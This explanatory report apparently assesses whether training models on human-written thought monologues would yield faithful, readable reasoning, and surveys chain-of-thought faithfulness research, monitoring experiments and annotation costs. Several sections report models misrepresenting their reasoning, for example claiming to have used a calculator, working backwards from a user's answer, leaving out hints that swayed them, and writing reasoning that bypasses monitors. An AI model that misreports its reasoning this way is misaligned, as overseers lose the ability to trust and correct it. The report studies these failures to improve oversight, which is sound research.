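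The researchers also traced three calculations that the model wrote out before its final answer. When it needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it did compute the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph showed only what looked like a guess. The third calculation was to multiply this cosine by 5, and the user said they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new one.

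A reader with a calculator could find that the cosine is actually about 0.755, with the angle in radians. But if the user's figure had been right, dividing it by 5 would have produced a correct line, and checking the arithmetic would not have shown that the model worked backwards. A monologue model could also work backwards from anything in the preceding text that suggests the answer.

These cases don't show how often written reasoning misdescribes how it was produced. The researchers got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those, the graphs captured only a small part of the computation.

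### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers measure how often a model's reasoning leaves out a real influence by planting the influence themselves. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that these features systematically changed the models' answers but never appeared in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) later tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

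Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. A hint counted as an influence if the model switched to that option, which happened in 10,276 cases with the five hints that consisted of added text. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the written reasoning relied on the hint. It did in 69.7% of cases on average, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation (R² = 0.07).

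DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and looser criteria may explain the difference. Young also scored the cases by a second method, which accepted any text containing certain key phrases and passed the rest to three other language models. The two methods often disagreed:

| Hint | Relied on the hint, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged the hint, according to the second method |
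|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor is probably so large because a model can mention the professor's opinion and then give other reasons for the answer. The monologue then contains the key phrases, but a reader wouldn't learn that the opinion determined the answer.

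The reasoning was still much more informative than the final answers. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers that users see. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. But Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 11.8% of 10,506 cases where models had followed a misleading hint, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it.

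Whether a model mentions an influence may also depend on how that influence would look to a person. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles, but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

The monologue model would learn from the writers how often to mention a hint, so its monologues could be unreliable even if every writer was honest. Suppose a certain kind of hint sways the writers in 30% of passages, and they always say so. The monologue model would learn to mention the hint in about 30% of passages. If the same hint changes the system's prediction in 80% of passages, the monologues can mention it for at most about 30 of every 80 predictions it changes, or 37.5%.

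Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. A network's computation involves too many parallel operations for a step-by-step narrative to include them all. When Zaman and Srivastava applied other measures of faithfulness, many of the texts that had failed the hint test passed, including more than half in some models. A text can't include everything, but it should mention a hint that changed the answer. Someone relying on a medical diagnosis would want to know that it depended on the patient's sex.

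### Traces from the wrong maze

The wording of a model's reasoning is hard to check against a standard, because there are many acceptable ways to explain a solution in English. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this difficulty by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. For the training data, a search program called A* solved each maze and printed a record of its steps, called a trace. A* always continues from the available cell with the lowest value of

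f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A cell that is 7 steps from the start, with the goal 7 columns and 5 rows away, has f = 7 + 12 = 19. Each line of the trace gives a cell's position, its g and its h, so a program can check whether the line is valid for that maze.

Models trained to write a trace of the search through a maze before giving the path did significantly better than models trained only on the paths, but they often found a correct path after writing an invalid trace. Other models, trained on mazes paired with traces from different mazes, performed about as well as those trained on correct traces, and better on types of maze that were not in the training data. Reinforcement learning made the models more accurate but didn't consistently make their traces more valid.

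A swapped trace contains no information about the maze the model has to solve, so its meaning can't have helped. *Position* (2025), which discusses the same experiments, suggests that the models may only need a consistent pattern to fit. The extra tokens also allow more computation, as filler tokens do. Either explanation would apply to monologues, so if human monologues improved a system's predictions, its developers wouldn't know whether the system was using the monologues' content. They would have to train a second system on monologues swapped between passages and see whether it improved less.

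It might well improve less, because the maze models had never been trained on language. They had half a billion weights each and learned the traces' notation only from the mazes, so in the swapped data the notation never meant anything. Developers of a monologue model would start with a model already trained on an enormous amount of text in which sentences usually fit their context. Experiments that alter the reasoning of such models show that they sometimes follow its content.

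### Imitating students who think aloud

It is also uncertain how closely a model can imitate human thinking. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used recordings of ten students who talked while solving chemistry problems with a tutoring program. For 630 steps, they gave GPT-4.1 the student's previous remark and asked it to continue as a novice would. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model reconstructed the entire problem and wrote a multi-step solution.

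The model generally wrote more than the students did, and its text followed more smoothly from the previous remark. On a scale where identical texts score 1, its text averaged 0.16 for similarity in meaning to what the student really said next, and only 0.19 when the model could also see the problem and the tutor's feedback. The model also overestimated the students. It gave them a 69% chance of getting the next step right, or 83% with the additional information, but they succeeded about 36% of the time.

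Borchers and colleagues prompted the model but didn't train it on the students' words. They expect a realistic imitation would probably require such training. Their results therefore don't show that a model trained on monologues would fail, but they are a reason not to replace the human writers with a prompt that asks a model to think like a person.

Training on transcripts of real students thinking aloud could make the monologue more human but less accurate as a description of the network's computation. Students hesitate and lose track partly because they can keep only a few things in mind at once. A model trained on their words might write "wait, was it two atoms or three?" even when the network already gives the right number a probability of 0.99. A reader would think the model was uncertain when it was only imitating the students' hesitation.

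### Reading the network alongside the text

Researchers could compare the monologue with what the network represents as it writes if they had a way to read those representations. This is partly possible with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates which words the activations at a given point make the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

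Let h be the activations in one layer. The researchers measured how a small change in h affects the activations in the final layer, at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J for each layer. The lens then computes

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token, norm rescales the activations and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The average over many texts picks out concepts that the model is generally ready to put into words, and not only those that affect the next word in one particular text.

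When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it wrote the numbers. The lens also showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the instruction nor the output. These representations seem to take part in reasoning, because when the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex problems. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

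On the marble problem, the lens might show "8" while the monologue model subtracts 9 from 17, and "13" once it adds the 5. If "13" appeared before the model had written anything, the written sum might reconstruct an answer the model already had. In another case, "biscuits" might rank high just before the system predicts "tea", although the monologue mentions only the kettle. A network can represent something without using it, so the researchers would then have to suppress the representation of biscuits and see whether the prediction changed.

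A monologue could agree with the lens and still misdescribe the model's computation. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, its results for the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable, and it misses most of what the network represents. It might entirely miss the automatic paths that Claude used to compute 36 + 59.

The lens also produces words, whereas people usually want statements. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". People would also need to know whether a statement serves as a goal, a belief or a supposition. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a running record of all of a system's most relevant goals, beliefs and other such attitudes. Chains of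 thought have an advantage here because they already consist of sentences, which makes them, in his words, "pre-interpreted".

Chalmers thinks chains of thought are often unfaithful and likely to leave out a great deal, and that they normally reveal something only about systems that use them to reason. A monologue that the output model bypasses would therefore normally reveal nothing about the model's computation, because its sentences, though easy to interpret, play no part in the prediction. One could train such a system to report its internal states accurately, but that is the problem thought logging was supposed to solve. Many researchers seem less cautious than Chalmers. An earlier version of *CoT Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret models.

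One result from Gurnee and colleagues gives the premise some support. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. Words such as "honest" appeared in the lens, and suppressing them removed most of the improvement. Training the model on what it would say if interrupted had therefore also changed what it represented without an interruption. Training on human monologues might likewise lead a network to represent the steps that people write down, and the monologues would become more accurate because the network had changed to match them. This seems less likely for tasks such as two-digit addition, where the network can already compute the right answer by other methods and replacing them would do little to reduce the loss.

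### Informative but incomplete

A text that leaves things out may still give an overseer enough information. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argues this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It first identifies a weakness in hint tests that Anthropic had run with multiple-choice questions. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 such questions twice without a hint, the model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. In a test that compares one attempt without a hint to one attempt with it, a change like this can look like the effect of an unmentioned hint.

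METR used mathematics problems with whole-number answers that a model had failed to solve in ten attempts. If the model solved a problem when given a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to an email exchange in which the reader has to solve a brainteaser and add 4. METR also measured whether the models could work out each clue without writing anything.

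METR distinguished strict faithfulness, which requires the text to acknowledge the clue, from a relaxed version that also accepts text showing every major step. Suppose the clue is that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. A model writes that in a dream it had to multiply 8 by 2, gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. The text credits an invented dream instead of the clue, so it isn't strictly faithful, but it meets the relaxed standard because it shows how the model got 23. METR examined 21,272 attempts with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning. Only three had text that plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

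METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and decide whether the model had really solved the problem. It recognised 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue, and 99% even where the clue was simple enough to use without written reasoning. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of the genuine solutions. If one attempt in 1,000 used a clue, o3 would raise about 38 false alarms for each real case, so a developer would need a further check before acting on a flag.

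The experiment was artificial, as METR acknowledges, because the prompts strongly urged the models to use the clues. METR also expects reasoning to reveal much less about simple influences, such as a bias in assessing job applications, because a model can act on them without writing anything down.

An imitated monologue might be harder to monitor than the texts METR studied. METR's detector could often recognise a clue because the reasoning didn't look like a normal solution. A monologue model imitates people, so its text may look like an honest attempt whatever the system is doing. The monologue would still be informative when the output model can't find the answer without it, because the steps to the answer would then have to appear in the text in some form.

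### Testing an imitated monologue directly

None of these experiments trained a model on monologues that people wrote while predicting or composing text. A direct test would need such a model and would have to look for cases in which the model and the writers respond to different things, because when both reach a word in the same way, a good imitation of the writers' monologues is also an accurate report of the model's computation.

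Researchers could prepare pairs of passages that differ in one detail, as in the biscuit test, and give them to both the writers and the trained system. The detail should be one that affects the system but rarely affects people, such as a punctuation habit that indicates which newspaper a text comes from. Details that sway the writers would not be very informative, because the monologue model would learn to mention them, and an output model that read the monologue might then be swayed by the mention, which would make the mention true.

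Suppose that changing the punctuation changes the model's prediction in 40% of passages, and that 2% of the writers' monologues mention punctuation. If the generated monologues also mention it in about 2% of passages, they are describing the writers. If they mention it far more often, and mainly in the passages where it changes the prediction, they are describing something about the model itself. The lower rate seems much more likely, because the writers' monologues would contain almost no examples of such descriptions.

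Researchers could test calculations by intervening in the network, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced a model's representation of Texas with one of California. While the monologue model works on 17 − 9, they would replace its representation of 8 with one of 7. If the network uses the calculation it writes down, the first line should end in 7, the next should read 7 + 5 = 12, and the output model should predict 12. If the first line ends in 7 but the monologue still ends in 13, without any visible correction, then the 13 did not come from the written sum.

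## How well models perform when trained on human-written reasoning

Developers would compare a system trained on human monologues with systems trained without human-written reasoning. The closest evidence on how it would perform comes from solutions to math and programming problems. In two experiments from 2025, models learned less from solutions written by people than from those written by other models.

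### Fifty competition problems

For *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) recruited volunteers who had competed in mathematics and were now students, professors or engineers. The volunteers solved 50 problems about as hard as those in the US olympiad and its qualifying rounds, such as finding all whole-number solutions of x² + 2y² = z². They had to document their thinking in great detail without copying the style of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

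The team then revised the solutions three times. The second version had labelled stages, including "But wait..." where the solver met an obstacle. The third added simple special cases of each problem, a technique teachers use with students. The fourth put the steps in the order someone might have discovered them.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion weights, separately on each version. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it on solutions that QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same developer, generated for the same 50 problems. They tested each fine-tuned model on 256 competition problems with numerical answers, with 64 attempts per problem. The table shows the average share of correct attempts, and the share of problems solved when the model's most common answer across the 64 attempts counts as its final answer.

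| Training text | Average attempt | Most common answer | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, version 1 | 5.5% | 15.2% | 2,679 |
| Human solutions, version 2 | 5.0% | 13.3% | 2,840 |
| Human solutions, version 3 | 3.9% | 10.9% | 3,088 |
| Human solutions, version 4 | 4.5% | 13.3% | 3,171 |
| Version 4, edited by a model following instructions | 7.8% | 18.0% | 2,591 |
| Version 4, edited by a model that also saw 20 QwQ solutions | 10.0% | 15.6% | 1,367 |
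| 50 solutions by QwQ | 19.3% | 33.6% | 3,444 |

Du and colleagues counted a model as reasoning only if it clearly beat Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger model that was not trained to reason at length and solved 11.7% of the problems in an average attempt. The base model met this standard after training on 20 of QwQ's solutions, scoring 17.1%. None of the human-written versions came close. Without further training, the base model scored 5.4% when its prompt included 20 of QwQ's solutions, about the same as after training on the best human-written version.

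The human solutions look better in the column for the most common answer. A correct answer can be the most common even if it is rare, as long as the wrong answers differ from one another. If 6 of 64 attempts give the right number and no wrong number appears more than 3 times, the most common answer is right although 91% of the attempts failed. After training on the first human version, the model's most common answer was right on 15.2% of the problems, close to the larger model's 16.1%. It could apparently find many of the same answers, but much less reliably.

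### Solutions written up afterwards

Du and colleagues suggest that people usually write up their reasoning after solving the problem, and so put conclusions before the steps that led to them. A reasoning model might find that two angles of a triangle are equal, then that another two are, and only then conclude that the triangle is equilateral. A person who already knows the result may state it first and prove it afterwards. A model that learns to write this way has to produce the conclusion before it has written any steps to base it on.

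The fourth version was supposed to correct this, but it scored lower than the first. Either the order of the steps isn't the main problem, or rewriting doesn't restore the original order. The fourth version showed how someone might have found the solution, not how the volunteer did. According to Ericsson and Simon, people report their thinking best while they are doing it. Recordings of the volunteers thinking aloud would have tested the explanation more directly and been closer to what MIRI and Dukakis wanted.

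Inconsistent style is another possible cause. Several people wrote the 50 solutions, so the model saw only a few examples of each person's way of explaining things, while QwQ's solutions were much more uniform. Performance improved after a model edited the human text, which fits this explanation. But the editing model also removed text it treated as repetitive, in one case cutting the average length by more than half. Someone reading a monologue may want to see the abandoned attempts and second thoughts that an editor would cut.

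Further tests with QwQ's solutions ruled out some simpler explanations. Training on fifty solutions that ended in a wrong answer worked as well as training on correct ones, with a score of 21.2%. The difficulty of the problems made little difference. Deleting the ten most frequent phrases like "but wait" left the score at 18.7%, which may explain why adding such phrases to the human solutions didn't help. Du and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters most, but they couldn't reproduce that structure by instructing people or prompting an ordinary model.

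Fifty solutions can't teach a model much mathematics. They mainly prompt it to use abilities it already has, and QwQ's text may be better at this for a closely related model. The same training on QwQ's text failed for Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights. The fourth human version contains about 160,000 tokens, while MIRI's full plan called for 25 million words of thoughts, roughly 200 times as much text. The experiment shows that a small amount of human reasoning is a poor substitute for a small amount of a reasoning model's text, but it doesn't show what a large collection of human reasoning could teach. Du and colleagues still think that carefully prepared human reasoning could work, and they published all four versions for others to use.

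### Learning more from wrong answers

The second experiment used more data and smaller models. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, took the human solutions from three standard datasets, GSM8K (word problems), MATH (competition problems) and MBPP (short Python programming exercises). They also had Gemma-2-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, write 64 solutions to each problem, and built one training set from solutions with correct final answers and another from solutions with wrong ones.

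The researchers then fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights on each set separately. Each GSM8K set contained 594 solutions, and each MBPP set contained 354. MATH has 7,500 problems with human solutions. In some tests, the researchers had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. The table gives the highest accuracy each model reached during training.

| Model and test | Human solutions | Model's solutions, wrong answers | Model's solutions, correct answers | Human solutions, paraphrased |
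|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39% | 59% | 58% | not tested |
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17% | 19% | 23% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH | 30% | 32% | 34% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 22% | 26% | 29% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 40% | 43% | 49% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MBPP | 28% | 45% | 47% | 46% |

Training on human solutions gave the lowest score in every row. Some of the differences are small, since two percentage points on the MATH test are only ten problems, but on GSM8K the gap was as large as 20 points. Gemma-2-2B scored 17% on MATH without any training when its prompt contained four worked examples, so training on human solutions gave it no advantage over including those examples in the prompt.

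Wrong final answers did so little harm because much of the reasoning before them was sound. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten with correct answers, of which four were fundamentally flawed.

One of the flawed solutions concerns a student who must choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. There are nine possible choices, of which three include both Algebra and Geometry, three include Algebra but not Geometry, and three include Geometry but not Algebra. Gemma also added 3 + 3 + 3, but it described the second and third groups as containing "another math course", so they overlapped with the first. A developer who keeps every solution with the right answer will keep this one, and a model trained on it learns to write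 steps that don't justify their result. Human solutions are less likely to contain such steps, but accuracy on final answers doesn't measure this advantage.

The correctness of the training solutions mattered when both training sets came from the same model and the task was hard. In Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones. The puzzle comes without human solutions to compare against.

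### The distance between human text and the model's own

Chandra and colleagues think that human solutions teach less because they are further from what the model would write itself. They estimate this distance using the model's log loss at the start of training. For Gemma-2-2B on MATH, the loss was 0.86 on human solutions and 0.57 on correct solutions by Gemma-2-27B, so the model typically gave the next token a probability of about 0.42 in the human solutions and 0.57 in Gemma-2-27B's.

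An invented example shows how this could get in the way of learning. Suppose a writer solves the first step of the marble problem with the words "17 take away 9 leaves 8", while the model would have written "17 − 9 = 8". If the model gives "leaves" a probability of 0.05 and then gives "8" a probability of 0.95, "leaves" adds 3.0 to the loss and "8" adds only 0.05. Training adjusts the model to predict both better, but most of the adjustment is to match this writer's phrasing. With a few hundred examples from many people, much of the training could go toward learning phrasing.

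The paraphrases support this explanation, since they kept the human solutions' content and still raised accuracy in all five tests. But they brought the text only slightly closer to the model, lowering perplexity from 3.996 to 3.873. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, so a perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The drop is small beside the seven points that Gemma-2-9B gained, and the paraphrases may have helped for some other reason, such as by making skipped steps explicit despite the instructions. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that loss and perplexity measure distance only indirectly.

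Text close to the model's own can also be useless for training. The researchers had Gemma-2-27B write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas, which the smaller model predicted as easily as good ones, with a starting loss of 0.59. After training on these alone, the smaller model's accuracy on MATH was 8%. When a quarter of the training solutions were of this kind and the rest were correct, accuracy was 18%, about the same as with human solutions. The content of the reasoning mattered here, unlike for the maze models of Valmeekam and colleagues.

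Monologues would probably differ more from a model's own text than the finished solutions in this experiment did, because little existing text reads like someone thinking aloud. A larger dataset should reduce the loss in performance, because a model trained on half a million monologues has already learned what they look like. Neither experiment had enough human text to test this.

Paraphrasing the human-written reasoning with another model is a compromise, and for Gemma-2-9B the paraphrases beat every other training set. But the monologue model would then imitate the other model's wording. That model might present a guess as a deduction or leave out a doubt, and readers would see its account of the writer's thinking. Developers could compare a sample of the paraphrases with the originals to see how often this happens.

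### OpenAI and the missing monologues

In a talk that OpenAI published in October 2024, Giambattista Parascandolo, one of the researchers behind o1, described asking GPT-3 to think step by step in 2021. This helped with simple problems, but the model couldn't think for long or reliably. He said better examples were hard to find because "people don't really write down their inner monologue anywhere". OpenAI eventually used reinforcement learning to let a model develop its own way of reasoning. MIRI had seen the same shortage of written monologues and tried to end it by paying writers.

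The claim that OpenAI compared the two approaches appears in *o1 - What is Going On?*, a commentator's video from September 2024, but Parascandolo didn't make it. According to the video, training on thousands of human examples works but scales poorly, and OpenAI found that it could do better with reasoning generated by the model. The same commentator's *ChatGPT o1* adds that OpenAI used no human-annotated reasoning steps. Both accounts are second-hand and give no figures. In its announcement of o1, OpenAI reported that the model solved 74% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition on its first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, and that its accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning. GPT-4o was not trained on human monologues, so this comparison doesn't show how well such training would have worked.

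The advantage was also limited to certain tasks. Ahmed El-Kishky, another speaker in the OpenAI talk, said that reasoning didn't help with personal writing or editing, and might hurt a little. People who compared answers for OpenAI preferred o1-preview by a large margin in mathematics and programming, but not in some tasks involving ordinary language. A program can check the answer to a competition problem, but not whether a plot choice in a story is good. MIRI chose fiction, so its data covered the kind of task where reinforcement learning helped least in 2024, although nobody has shown that human-written thoughts would have improved the stories.

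### Thoughts before ordinary text

The next-word proposal applies to text of every kind, most of which isn't a solution to anything. Whether written steps should help there depends on how they divide up the choice of a word. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat a prediction as a choice among N possible answers. In their simplified theory, the probability of a mistake when answering at once grows in proportion to

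N^(2/d)

where d measures how many independent ways the inputs can vary. If the model instead takes n steps with m options each, so that mⁿ = N, the probability of a mistake is at most proportional to

n · m^(2/d)

These examples use d = 4. With 10,000 possible answers, answering at once gives 100, while four steps with ten options each give 4 × √10, or about 12.6. With only four possible answers, answering at once gives 2, while two steps with two options each give about 2.8. Steps help when they split a large choice into small ones. If a model is only choosing among four drinks, a monologue may mostly add opportunities for error.

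Nadgir and colleagues also measured how uncertain Qwen3-32B was about each next token. It was about a tenth as uncertain in human-written solutions to GSM8K problems as in Wikipedia articles. When it had to answer a GSM8K problem immediately, it was about as uncertain as it was about the next token of an article. The written steps replaced one hard prediction with many easy ones, which was possible because the problem determines its answer. In an article, several continuations are often equally good, and reasoning can't reveal which one the author chose.

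An earlier experiment tried something very close to Dukakis's proposal, but without human writers. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, trained Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion weights, to write a short thought after every token of ordinary web pages and mathematical texts. At each position the model generates several thoughts and then predicts the following text. The reward for a thought is

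reward = ln p(following tokens | text, thought) − ln p̄(following tokens | text)

where p̄ is the average probability over all the thoughts generated at that position. Training makes a thought more likely if it led to a better prediction than the average one. Zelikman and colleagues counted several of the following tokens and not only the next one, because they wanted thoughts to concern the meaning of what comes next more than its exact wording.

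At first, the unfamiliar thoughts would have made predictions worse. The researchers therefore added a small network that decides how far each thought should count. Every possible next token receives the combined score

w · (score with the thought) + (1 − w) · (score without it)

and the network chooses w separately for each position. Dukakis's interface could make good use of such a number. If w is close to 0, the thought hardly affected the word, and the program could leave it out of the mouse-over window. A high w would be less conclusive, since the prediction made after the thought may still rest mostly on the preceding text.

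After this training, the model answered 10.9% of GSM8K problems correctly without writing out a solution, up from 5.9%, and its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, rose from 36.3% to 47.2%, without being trained on either benchmark. Longer thoughts helped more. Compared with a model trained on the same text without thoughts, its predictions improved much more on difficult tokens than on others. This result supports Dukakis's later expectation that monologues would matter mainly for the trickier words. Zelikman and colleagues note that an ideal language model would gain nothing from the thoughts, and the same is true of generated monologues. The scores are very low by current standards, and the experiment matters today mainly because it shows that thoughts can improve the prediction of ordinary text.

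### Performance without human wording

Zelikman and colleagues gave several reasons against training on human-written reasoning. It is expensive and hard to scale, its quality depends on the annotators' ability, and people write things that the model would be unlikely to write, a difference that Chandra and colleagues later measured. Zelikman and colleagues also saw no clear way for such a model to solve problems that its annotators couldn't. This objection is serious for next-word prediction, where people are already worse than small models. It matters less if the aim is a system that reasons about as well as a competent person, in a way that such a person can follow.

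Quiet-STaR's reward does not take that aim into account. Suppose the model generates three thoughts for the marble problem: the correct sum in English, a sum with a mistake, and the code "mar 8 vv 13 13". If the probabilities of 13 after these thoughts are again 0.95, 0.02 and 0.99, and only the next token counts, the rewards are 0.37, −3.49 and 0.42. Zelikman and colleagues ignored negative rewards because this made training more stable, so the thought with the mistake would have no effect, and training would reinforce the code slightly more than the correct English sum. However, a model that starts out writing English would rarely produce such a code, and training can reinforce only what the model writes.

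Imitating human wording would remove this incentive, but evidence from mathematics and programming suggests it would also reduce accuracy. How much accuracy a developer should give up depends on how readable the model's reasoning would be otherwise. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues found the reasoning of five models almost completely legible, although nobody had written monologues for them. As long as this remains true, human wording can do little to improve readability.

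Developers may not be able to keep relying on reading models' chains of thought. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that OpenAI can do so less and less, for three reasons: reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. A separately trained monologue model would avoid the first problem, because developers could supervise the messages without training the monologues. It would not stop models from doing more without writing it down, which makes them more likely to bypass the monologue.

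## What it costs to write and run the monologues

Developers would pay people to write the monologues used for training, and would also pay for computing whenever the trained model writes its own. MIRI's terms allow a rough estimate of what the writers would cost.

### From a story step to a single word

MIRI's first rate was $20 for a step of about 300 words, or 6.7 cents a word. Its $1 million prize for 100 runs of 300,000 words each comes to 3.3 cents a word. Both word counts include the story as well as the thoughts. MIRI expected the winner of the $1 million to pay for the writing out of it and keep the rest, so the writers might have earned less than 3.3 cents a word.

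At these rates, a 50-word monologue for the next-word proposal would cost between $1.67 and $3.33, and a million would cost $1.7 million to $3.3 million. This assumes that people write as fast as MIRI expected its authors to. MIRI allowed two months for a run, about 330 working hours, which meant writing 900 words an hour. At that pace, 50 words would take 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The people who guessed tokens for Shlegeris and colleagues took about half a minute per guess without writing anything down, so the pace seems realistic for someone who already knows the passage.

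A developer who wants one difficult word from each of a million documents also has to pay writers to read the documents. If a writer reads 500 words first, at 250 words a minute, each monologue takes two minutes longer and costs 60% more. Choosing several words from each document would reduce the reading per monologue, but the data would cover fewer kinds of text.

Discarding wrong guesses would raise the price further. If writers were right 29% of the time, as Shlegeris and colleagues' participants were, a developer would pay for an average of 3.4 monologues to get one that led to the right token. That would come to $5.75 to $11.50 for each monologue kept. The price would probably be lower for whole words and higher for difficult ones.

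### Why people could annotate only a sample

Developers train language models on far more text than people could annotate. Semafor's *Inside Turing, the company gathering human data for every major AI company* describes Common Crawl, a collection of web pages used for training, as containing petabytes of data. One petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes, and an English word with the space after it takes up about 6 bytes. If only 1% of a single petabyte is usable prose and the rest is page code, duplicates and junk, that still leaves about 1.7 trillion words.

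Writing a monologue for every word would cost $2.8 trillion at the lower rate and take 47 million people a year. Covering one word in 20 would cost about $140 billion, which is still impossible. A large company could easily afford a million monologues, but they would cover only one word in 1.7 million.

The proposal can work if writers annotate only a sample of the corpus, because the monologue model is meant to write monologues for the rest. The output model is harder to train from a sample, since it needs a monologue for every word it trains on. It could first train on the whole corpus in the usual way and then learn to use monologues from the sample. But by then it would already be good at predicting words without monologues, so it would be more likely to bypass them.

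### What experts earned in 2025 and 2026

MIRI's terms work out to about $30 to $60 an hour. AI companies have since begun hiring skilled writers and professionals in large numbers, mostly through intermediaries. One intermediary, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). One day's pay is over three times MIRI's budget for its entire project and would cover more than a million next-word monologues at MIRI's rates.

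Reported hourly pay for AI trainers ranges from $30 to $400. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* gives an average of $111 at Mercor, from the company's own website, and $31 for AI trainers in general, which Mercor calculated from figures on job sites. AFP (2025) reported $30 to $50 for experts in subjects such as biology at Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI. The closest match to MIRI's authors is probably a Mercor position for a writing expert, which Moneywise found advertised at $75 to $150. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that poets could earn up to $150. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which relays a Bloomberg report, gives $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $400 for civil rights attorneys.

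The table applies some of these rates to people who write 900 words an hour. It leaves out reading time, discarded guesses and the intermediary's fee.

| Hourly pay | Cost per word | One 50-word monologue | A million monologues | MIRI's 30 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $31 (average AI trainer) | 3.4 cents | $1.72 | $1.7 million | $1.0 million |
| $50 (top rate at Outlier) | 5.6 cents | $2.78 | $2.8 million | $1.7 million |
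| $111 (average at Mercor) | 12.3 cents | $6.17 | $6.2 million | $3.7 million |
| $150 (top rate for writing experts) | 16.7 cents | $8.33 | $8.3 million | $5.0 million |
| $400 (civil rights attorney) | 44.4 cents | $22.22 | $22.2 million | $13.3 million |

Advertised pay rates can be misleading. Dagens PS mentions workers who reported earning as little as €3 an hour, while one company promised €26 or more. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay published by Reboot, describes contractors who write questions to defeat a model and receive nothing if it answers too easily. The essay also claims that AI companies will pay more than 100 times the advertised $50 an hour for a few more points on reasoning tests. If so, buyers spend far more on this kind of data than the pay rates suggest.

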